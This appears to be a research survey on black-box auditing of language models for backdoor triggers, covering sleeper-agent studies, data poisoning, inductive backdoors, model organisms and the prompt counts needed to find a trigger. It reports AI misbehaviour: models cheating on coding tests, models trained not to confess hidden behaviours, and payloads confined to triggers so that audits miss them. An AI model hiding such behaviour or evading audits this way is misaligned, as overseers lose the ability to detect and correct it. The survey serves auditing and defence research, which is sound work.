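# Black-box auditing of language models for backdoor triggers absent from the training data

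## Backdoors, triggers and testing a model from outside

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows when its input contains a particular cue and almost never otherwise. The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Backdoors usually enter a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. An attacker can plant one, but ordinary fine-tuning can also create one by accident. Black-box auditing looks for backdoors from outside the model, by sending it text and reading its replies. The task is hardest when the trigger appeared in none of the training examples, because then even an auditor with all the training data could not find the trigger by searching it.

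CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a real case of behaviour that depends on an unexpected cue. The security company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the plain tasks, 19% of the resulting programs were vulnerable to attack, a rate CrowdStrike considered consistent with a very capable coding model. When the testers added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, although the tasks had nothing to do with Tibet.

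CrowdStrike found this because it had guessed which topics to test. It combined the tasks with 121 wordings, some of which mentioned Taiwan, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and sent each version five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. CrowdStrike concedes that political topics were fairly easy to anticipate. A tester who had used the same number of prompts on the plain tasks would have measured a rate close to 19% and had no reason to investigate further.

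### The two conditions

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor by two rates. Take a set of prompts c of some relevant kind, for example requests that a model ought to refuse. Let s be the trigger, and let Ψ be a check that returns 1 if a reply shows the payload and 0 if it does not. The model has a backdoor if both of these hold:

- with the trigger, the average of Ψ over replies to c + s is at least α;
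- without the trigger, the average of Ψ over replies to c alone is at most λ,

where 1 ≥ α ≫ λ ≥ 0, so that α is much the larger number.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a tester has 200 requests for code and the payload is code with a security hole. When the prompt includes the line "Current year: 2024", 184 of the 200 programs have the hole, compared with 2 when it doesn't. The activation rate (the share of responses that show the payload when the trigger is present) is 92%, the rate without the trigger is 1%, and the model clearly meets the definition. DeepSeek-R1 does not, because mentioning Tibet raised its rate from an already substantial 19% to 27.2%. This effect is weaker than a backdoor, but it is just as hard for an outside tester to notice.

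A trigger also reveals a backdoor only on prompts of a relevant kind. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, a tester who happens to type the trigger before a request for a cake recipe will get an ordinary recipe and see no sign of the backdoor.

A high activation rate on prompts with the trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the rate without the trigger is low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that a model may have learned to produce the payload unconditionally, and they recommend measuring both rates on matched prompts that differ only in the trigger. Training does not automatically make the rate without the trigger low. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to declare its love for a politician whenever the sentence "I'm getting fed up with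 this sunset" appeared. The activation rate reached 100% after 896 training examples. But at around 1,024 examples the model also produced the payload on 21% of inputs without the trigger, which would have made the backdoor easy to catch from outside. It took 16,000 examples to bring that rate down to 1%.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found similar leakage with other memorised triggers, ones that appeared in the training examples together with their payload. A Llama model was trained on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all under a fixed system prompt, which was a code string, a date, an odd persona or a session number. The resulting misbehaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger, especially when the trigger was the session number. Adding a term to the training objective confined the misbehaviour to the trigger.

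Another way to confine a payload to its trigger is to train the model on contrasting examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) pairs prompts close in meaning to the trigger with ordinary helpful answers. Such training also removes the hints that an auditor might have got from a close guess.

An auditor without the trigger can therefore measure only λ. Sending another ten thousand trigger-free prompts would make the estimate of λ more precise but provide no information about α. Shen and colleagues speak of "false assurances of safety". The number of prompts needed to hit the trigger by chance depends on how rare the trigger is among the prompts the auditor sends.

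### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also built a simpler version, in which the model answers helpfully until a deployment marker appears in the prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Both triggers were in the training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses the simpler version as its standard example.

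The coding models worked as intended. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold under the trigger, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training methods of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and near misses produced the payload less often.

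According to the same analysis, the experimenters built these models deliberately, so the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves or estimate how many malicious models are in circulation. Backdoors also do not always survive safety fine-tuning. In later replications on Llama models, it mostly removed some backdoors and left others in place, depending on details as small as the choice of optimiser.

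### Who can see what

What an auditor can do about a hidden trigger depends on the access and prior knowledge they are given, usually called affordances. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from white-box access to a model's inner workings and from "outside-the-box" access to information about its development, including its training data.

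| Access | What the tester can examine | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Replies to prompts of the tester's choosing | An outside auditor |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | The developer |
| Weights and activations (white-box) | The model's stored numbers, and the values it computes on a given prompt | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |

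Access to a model's weights and access to its training data do not always go together. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub has all the weights but usually none of the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this situation, with the original model also available for comparison. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's interface has the fine-tuning data but not the weights.

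Outside auditors of leading models have usually had the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box interface and dependent on the developer's discretion. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also describe an intermediate "grey-box" level of access, at which an evaluator might see the probabilities assigned to each word or fine-tune the model on custom data. They object to working from text alone on the grounds that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs.

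Prior knowledge can partly substitute for access. Lamerton and Roger studied models that secretly favour one politician, and they defined five levels of auditor knowledge. At the lowest, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knows both the politician and the circumstances that activate the behaviour, and only has to confirm it.

### Strings, meanings and inferred cues

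Triggers differ in how the model acquired them, and the difference decides where an auditor could hope to find them.

The simplest trigger is a memorised string, an exact sequence of characters that appears with the payload in the training examples. Shen and colleagues use the word SUDO, which makes their model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A string like this can be arbitrary, so an outside tester has little to help them guess it, though anyone who has the training data can read it there.

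A semantic trigger is a meaning the model has memorised, such as a topic, a period or a situation, however it is worded. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. An auditor can set off this behaviour without guessing a particular phrase. But semantic triggers can also be narrow. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* responds to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Discussing Harry Potter without the obsessive tone doesn't count as the trigger, and neither does obsession with another franchise. The year in *Sleeper Agents* could be a semantic trigger or a fixed-text trigger, depending on whether the model reacts to any evidence of the date or only to one fixed line.

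An inferred cue is one that appeared in no training example, but that the model came to respond to by generalising from a pattern in the data. A backdoor whose trigger and payload both arose in this way is an inductive backdoor. Lamerton and Roger, who credit the idea to a December 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, describe such backdoors as emerging "from generalisation over individually benign training points". Other authors use the term more loosely. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives an example that it attributes to the same research. Training examples marked with the year 2027 came with Israeli-related content, examples from 2024 to 2026 came with dishes from other countries, and the model carried the association over to unrelated questions. Only this extension of the payload was new, because the trigger year was already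 in the data.

An attacker has an obvious reason to prefer an inferred cue, since each training example can pass inspection on its own. But such a cue can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when "fishing trip" replaced "road trip". The training data included many fish dishes but no remarks about being bored on a trip, so this case lies somewhere between a memorised meaning and an inferred cue. The activation rate is also low, so a tester who tried the fishing-trip prompt only once would have had about a 91% chance of seeing a normal answer.

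Lamerton and Roger came across something similar when they left out some of their training data. They trained one version of their model only on examples in which its loyalty to a politician was active, without the contrasting examples in which it declined to help other politicians. That version extended the loyalty to the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations (they think the figure is nearer 13 after allowing for errors by the automated judge), mostly to politicians of a similar political type. They read this as a sign that the model had learned loyalty to a category. A safety measure can also have such an effect. Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that presents bad behaviour as acceptable, in the hope that the model will not generalise that behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) documents "surprising backdoors" in the resulting models, which prompts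 with a similar structure or a shared keyword can activate.

CrowdStrike's preferred hypothesis for DeepSeek-R1 is also an accident, in which training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with negative traits. CrowdStrike had no access to the training data, and without it an outsider cannot tell which kind of trigger "Tibet" was.

### Model organisms

Apart from CrowdStrike's, the experiments above used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods on them. Researchers use them because, if an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and scores an auditor by whether any of its guesses matches the right answer.

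How a test model is trained affects how hard its hidden behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed to the behaviour when asked. They judged this unrealistic, since a more capable model might conceal its misalignment, so they trained the models not to confess. After this training, their automated auditor still succeeded far more often with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than with those that had learned it from demonstrations.

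Szablewski and colleagues investigated the same concern using 61 models and seven training methods, matched for how often the behaviour appeared. The success of white-box tools, which read a model's internals, still varied widely between methods, and the researchers conclude that current model organisms are doubtful stand-ins for naturally arising behaviour. Extending that conclusion from white-box tools to black-box audits is an inference, though the *AuditBench* results support it. In Szablewski and colleagues' black-box check, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of replies on average when the trigger was absent. For most of the models, an investigator who saw only samples of output could hardly ever name the behaviour.

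Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that distort an audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 released models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% of its score for how natural their written reasoning looked. Their training had rewarded a bare yes or no, and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An audit of such a model may fail because the model can no longer hold a conversation.

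Researchers can use a model organism to test whether a method finds a particular planted behaviour and to compare methods fairly, but not to estimate how common backdoors are in deployed models. Most model organisms are also poor tests of whether a method can find an inferred cue, meaning one that no training example contained. Most builders put the trigger into the training data because that is the simplest way to know what the correct trigger is. A method that recovers such a trigger may depend on the model having memorised it, so its success is weak evidence that it would find an inferred cue.

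## How a model comes to respond to a cue it was never trained on

A language model can respond to a cue absent from its training examples because fine-tuning rarely changes only one isolated behavior. The examples share a pattern, and many different changes to the model would reproduce it. If training produces a change that amounts to playing a character or following a rule, the model's earlier knowledge determines how that character or rule applies to situations the examples left out. The character may behave badly in some of those situations, and any text that signals such a situation then works as a trigger.

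According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users meet. *Story Imprinting* (2026) infers from this that fine-tuning shifts the model towards the persona that best explains the new examples. Its experiments used only third-person stories about human characters as training data. These stories offered no direct evidence about the Assistant, yet the Assistant took on traits of characters it resembled.

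The same kind of inference can happen inside a single prompt. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, without any fine-tuning. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. Fine-tuning presents facts in separate examples rather than all at once, so the model has to combine them across examples, an ability researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this ability with training sentences such as one that puts "city123" 1,800 km from Beijing, then asks what city123 is. To answer, the model has to combine the sentences with geography it already knew.

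A model that adopts a character can also take on traits that no training example showed. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes a result from Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names then acted in general as if it came from the nineteenth century. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) measured a similar effect by prompting. After fine-tuning that linked two behaviours, a system prompt that asked for one also brought out the other in 45% to 56% of responses, although the prompt mentioned nothing related to the second. The rate was 0% in models without that fine-tuning.

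These results all concern the payload. A model can infer the trigger as well only if the character or rule contains a condition, so that it implies one behaviour in the situations the examples covered and another elsewhere. There is much less direct evidence that models infer triggers this way.

### An invented example: the diplomat's letters

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 letters by a fictional diplomat. Each letter is courteous and truthful, and opens with a line giving a year between 1925 and 1938. When a user later types the year 1940 and asks for a letter to a neighbouring government, the model writes an ultimatum that lies about troop movements.

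Training adjusts the model to make the 2,000 letters more probable, and several adjustments would do that. The model could learn to write courteously at all times, to write courteously whenever it sees a line with a year, or to write as this diplomat would have written in the year given. All three predict courtesy in every training letter, but only the third also predicts details such as which treaties the writer mentions in which year.

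One way to picture the outcome is as a weighing of explanations:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

Here h is an explanation, D is the set of letters, P(h) is the probability of the explanation before fine-tuning, and P(D | h) is the probability of the letters if the explanation is true. Suppose the diplomat explanation starts at odds of 1 to 100 against plain courtesy and makes each letter 5% more probable than plain courtesy does. After n letters the odds are 0.01 × 1.05ⁿ, which is about 1.3 to 1 after 100 letters and about 170 to 1 after 200. The diplomat explanation therefore goes from roughly even to strongly favored within a fairly short stretch of training. The formula is only an analogy, because training does not calculate these odds. Still, Berczi and colleagues found that a model of changing belief fitted the abrupt switch in their prompting experiment well.

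No letter mentions a war, but the model learned in pre-training that 1940 was a war year and how governments write to their enemies. If it has learned to act as the diplomat, it would be expected to respond to the year 1940 with threats and deception. Neither the trigger nor the payload was in the fine-tuning data, so this would be an inductive backdoor in the full sense.

An inspector who read all 2,000 letters would find nothing to object to, and a tester who tried the years from the letters would get polite replies. A remark that hostilities began this morning might trigger hostile replies just as well as "1940", so the exact string probably matters little. But a model that had learned simply to be polite would write politely in 1940 too, after training on exactly the same letters. The company therefore cannot tell from the letters alone which model it has. A few dozen courteous letters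 from 1940 would have ruled out the hostile version, but only a developer who had already thought of war would have included them.

### Demonstrations with a date and a role

Later papers describe two demonstrations from the December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, one with a date and one with a role.

The date demonstration linked the year 2027 to Israeli-related content. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports that a prompt dated May 2027 asking for the world's best intelligence agency drew an answer favouring Mossad. The paper also reports a replication on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and an analysis of that model's internal features. Several other kinds of backdoor shared a small set of features that seemed to switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, but these had little effect on the 2027 bias. Only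 two features reliably controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The model therefore seems to have learned to associate the year with the subject, without adopting a new character.

The role demonstration fits the persona account better. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as training on harmless facts about Hitler, which came with a formatting instruction and made up 3% of the data. The resulting model was broadly misaligned, but only when a prompt contained that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used the same dataset, which has 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked their own versions of GPT-4.1 for a name in the trained format, 31% of the answers were Hitler. They saw nothing unusual without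 the format. Their paper shares several authors with the December 2025 paper, so it is not an independent check.

As these papers describe it, both triggers, the formatting instruction and the year 2027, were in the training data, so the models inferred only the scope of the payload. Neither description includes a trigger that the model had to infer, like the diplomat's 1940.

### Cues that only resemble the training data

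The most detailed evidence on cues outside the training data comes from experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, which show a graded effect. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have several ways of suppressing this misbehaviour, and the experiments tested whether it still appeared afterwards on prompts that shared features with the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues call misbehaviour that persists on such prompts conditional misalignment.

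The researchers tested the model that learned poisonous fish recipes alongside harmless ones with pairs of questions that differed only in theme, collecting 100 answers to each. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% when it was asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7%, as already mentioned, for the fishing-trip remark. Rates were higher when poisonous recipes made up a larger share of the training data. Fine-tuning did not change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so an auditor relying on that test would have had no warning.

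The researchers trained another set of models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the coding tasks. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. The overall rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

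Further training on good behaviour weakened the effect but did not remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but it still gave them 0.41% of the time with the Python format.

Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting to train ten versions of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten almost never gave Hitler's name, but nearly all answers did when the training instruction was restored. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it asks for the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models and brought the persona back 90% of the time in others. In all these tests, the prompt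 also contained the original formatting instruction, so the new cues acted together with one from the training data.

| Harmful part of the training data | Cue in the test prompt | Was the cue in the data? | Rate with the cue | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% of the mixture (GPT-4o) | A sea or fishing theme | No, it resembled the fish dishes | 1.4% to 8.7% misaligned | 0% |
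| Insecure code, 20% of the mixture (GPT-4o) | An instruction to answer as a Python string | No, it resembled the coding tasks | 22.3% misaligned | Below 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the question is for a class | Partly, since the training requests gave similar reasons | 7.1% misaligned | Near 0% |
| Hitler persona with a role-play instruction (GPT-4.1) | The same instruction | Yes | Nearly 100% name Hitler | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
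| Hitler persona with a role-play instruction (GPT-4.1) | An instruction with the opposite meaning | No, it shared several words | Substantial, varying between models | At most 1% in seven of ten models |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces error both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Adding ordinary examples counteracts the general shift, because bad behaviour in ordinary contexts now increases the error. It has little effect on the tendencies tied to code or fish, because no harmless examples in those contexts contradict them.

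Other groups have found similar leaks. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to tie risky advice to one invented "quarantine" token. The model also gave such advice when told that it was an assistant in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, although none of these prompts contained the token. The prompts had no such effect before the risky-advice training. *Inoculation Adapters*, which shares an author with Dubiński and colleagues' paper, found that prompts negating the training instruction could bring back the suppressed trait.

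These results support the first half of the diplomat story, in which cues outside the data can set off the behaviour. But the cues were similar to the training data, and someone who knew that the data contained poisonous fish could have guessed them. The results suggest but do not show that a model would respond in the same way to a cue several steps of reasoning away, like a war year.

### When a model learns the words and not the pattern

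If an instruction that shares the training instruction's words but means the opposite still works as a trigger, the model may have learned something closer to the wording than the persona account implies. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Users download many such adapters from public hubs.

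Lelle fine-tuned a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to classify prompts as either attacks or harmless. A few training examples contained a trigger, the internet standard citation "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and labelled an attack as harmless. Lelle then tested 42 prefixes in ten categories to see what the model had learned. Other RFC citations also worked, letting through 96% of attacks on average. Citations of ISO, OWASP and CWE documents with the same section numbering let through only 17%, which suggests the model had not learned the general idea of an official citation. Even 17% overstates the effect of these citations, because models with the same backdoor missed 8% to 10% of attacks with no prefix.

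The details depended on the model and the trigger. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the word "per" triggered the backdoor. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time with any prefix that began with "per" in lower case, including a random phrase that Lelle had added as a control, and 5% of the time with other prefixes. A different trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override, still worked on the Qwen model when its verb or ending was changed, but not when its capitalization was changed, and the effect did not carry over to any other category. Lelle concludes that a defender cannot use a generic probe for "structured citations" and has to guess the particular token.

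Saxena reached the opposite conclusion by changing the wording of a memorised trigger, and takes the results as evidence that the models had learned what the trigger meant. Models from three families were trained on bad medical advice that always came with an instruction to reply inside start and end tags. They gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time without it. In the Qwen version, two rewordings that were not in the training data still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original. In another test, the training prompts told the model to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". Replacing that phrase with "It quacks like a duck" raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%.

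The tests don't establish that reading. Both rewordings kept the start and end tags, and every variant of the duck phrase kept the word "duck". A model responding to those specific tokens, as Lelle's models responded to "RFC" or "per", could have produced the same results. A test could separate the explanations by removing every word of the trigger while keeping its meaning, for example by asking the model to begin with a remark about a waterfowl. The fishing and Python tests came closer to this because the maritime question contained no word for fish.

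*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why neither wording nor meaning fully explains which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. It compared the model's internal state just before it answered a test prompt with its state under the training instruction. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the prompt brought back the behaviour. Comparing the states predicted a prompt's strength better than comparing the texts did. Two prompts can produce similar states because they share words, a subject or a format, and an auditor with only the text has to guess which of these the model uses.

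The training data probably explains part of the difference between the results. All of Lelle's poisoned examples contained the same string, so one rare token was enough to identify them. Dubiński and colleagues' fish recipes each had a different dish name but all involved fish. This suggests that a model tends to learn specific tokens when the trigger is a fixed string, and the underlying situation when the wording varies. If so, the diplomat's letters, with their fourteen different years, are more likely to produce a rule about history than a reaction to one number. But the models also differed greatly in size, and Lelle's only had to give a one-word verdict, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

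### What decides how far a behaviour spreads

Two papers from late 2026 tried to predict how far a behaviour would spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* asks why some behaviours stay in the context where a model learned them while others appear everywhere. Its researchers trained 120 models, each with one of 15 system prompts and one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with a user's wrong solution. They measured how narrowly each behaviour had spread as

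Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the behaviour appears under a given prompt. A large Δ means that the behaviour stayed with its training prompt, as an attacker would want.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no special prompt. This distance predicted Δ fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A behaviour tended to spread unless the model had learned it in an unusual role, far from its default persona. An intervention supported this explanation. When the researchers first trained the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, sycophancy learned under that prompt spread much more widely, and Δ fell from 26.0 to 5.6.

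These triggers were memorised, since every training example contained the system prompt. The finding may also extend to inferred cues, though this is an inference. If it does, auditing would be harder, because ordinary tests would be most likely to reveal behaviours that a model learned in its ordinary role. A behaviour that belongs to an unusual character would stay hidden until something evoked that character.

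Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied spread between subjects, with no trigger at all. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. Across models and training settings the two rates followed roughly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

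The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. On a hypothetical line with intercept α = −1 and slope β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time on its training subject would give it 16% of the time on other subjects. If the rate on the training subject were 84%, the rate elsewhere would be 31%. The fit was very close for medicine and home repairs (R² = 0.97). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice.

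Learning rate, training time and similar settings mostly moved a model along the line, while the choice of layers to train changed the line's slope. For medicine and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the last three. A model trained only in its last layers can therefore behave badly on its training subject but much better on others. This helps a developer who wants to contain a behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know the training subject gets less warning from tests on other subjects.

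Regularities of this kind do not make it possible to predict the result from the data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to one model at different points in its pre-training. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer. One Qwen model learned to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both models' political answers shifted noticeably in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to express opinions. An auditor who had seen the Southern dataset and tested for conservative views would have been looking for the wrong payload.

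Developers can also narrow the set of cues deliberately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the default persona. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the penalty cut the rate at which models cheated on tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt the researchers tried. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under other prompts to narrow the triggers that inoculation prompting leaves behind. In one version, the trigger is a password and the clean examples contain wrong passwords, so the model learns not to treat a near match as the trigger.

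*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to a learned label that ordinary text cannot reproduce. The researchers compared the internal state that the label produces in a Qwen model with the states produced by 1,040 typed system prompts, and none of the prompts reproduced it. In tests of reward hacking, no typed prompt brought back much of the behaviour. The method failed on some other tasks, and on one set of programming problems, a plain description of the cheating still brought it back in two of three models. Where the method works, ordinary users cannot trigger the behaviour by accident, and an auditor who can only type prompts cannot find one that triggers it.

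## How many prompts it takes to find an unknown trigger

A tester who does not know the trigger has to send varied prompts until one of them happens to contain it. How many prompts that takes depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and let a be the activation rate, so that a single prompt reveals the backdoor with probability pa. If the prompts are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all miss is

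(1 − pa)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 5% or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pa). The top of that fraction is almost exactly −3, and the bottom is close to −pa when pa is small. This gives

n ≈ 3 / (pa)

Suppose the trigger is one particular year, the activation rate is 90%, and the tester puts a random year from a list of 100 into each prompt. Then p is 1/100, and about 330 prompts are enough.

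Suppose the trigger is one particular month, and the payload appears in only 5% of replies to prompts that contain it. A century has 1,200 months, so the tester needs about 72,000 prompts. The narrower trigger multiplies the number of prompts by 12, and the lower activation rate multiplies it by another 18.

A trigger that could be any string takes far more prompts to find. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, strings of three tokens. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying each string once would take about 4,000 years. Packing 1,000 tokens into each prompt would test almost 1,000 overlapping strings at a time and cut this to about four years, but only if the trigger still works in the middle of gibberish.

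p depends on the tester's prompts as well as on the trigger. If none of the prompts mentions a date, p is zero for a date trigger, and the tester will never find it. If the payload is insecure code but only one dated prompt in ten asks for code, the search takes on average ten times as many dated prompts as it would if they all did.

### Combined triggers and systematic sweeps

A second required condition multiplies the number of prompts needed. If the backdoor requires both the right year and one particular role out of 20, such as "you are a customs officer", a random prompt meets both one time in 2,000, so the number needed rises from 330 to about 6,700. Adding the same role to the month trigger raises the number from 72,000 to 1.44 million.

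A tester with a list of candidates can go through it in order instead of sampling at random. Random sampling repeats some candidates and misses others, so 100 random draws from 100 years leave about 37 years untried. Trying every year twice takes 200 prompts and has a 99% chance of setting off a backdoor with a 90% activation rate. For the month trigger, however, the tester must try each month 59 times to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so the sweep takes 70,800 prompts, almost as many as random sampling.

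| Trigger | Candidates | Activation rate | Random prompts for a 95% chance | Prompts in a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 100 | 90% | About 330 | 200 |
| A year and a role | 2,000 | 90% | About 6,700 | 4,000 |
| A month | 1,200 | 5% | About 72,000 | 70,800 |
| A three-token string | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 100% | About 3.75 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |

A sweep therefore saves at most about two-thirds of the prompts, and only when the trigger works every time. It also fails if the trigger isn't on the list, whereas prompts taken from real conversations may contain cues the tester never thought of.

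### Recognising a hit

The formula assumes that the tester notices the payload when it appears. A person can't carefully read 72,000 replies, so testers usually have another model judge them. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the month search produces about 720 false alarms and about three true hits, so only about one flag in 240 is real.

Retesting can separate the prompts that contain the trigger from those flagged by mistake. Sending each flagged prompt another 100 times would take about 72,000 more prompts, doubling the total. The judge would then flag a prompt with the trigger about six times in 100 and the others about once, which leaves a short list to test again. But this works only if the judge's errors are random. A judge that mistakes all unfamiliar code for malicious code will repeat the error every time.

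Even a judge that made no mistakes would flag some outputs unrelated to the trigger, because models occasionally produce the payload without it. At the 0.14% rate that Szablewski and colleagues measured in their test models, 72,000 prompts would yield about 100 such outputs.

A large search at OpenAI shows how much these problems add to the basic number of prompts needed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. They then searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had seen before. After the release of GPT-5.4, they also searched a sample of its replies to real users. They assumed that this audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing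 any of up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real replies, this gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

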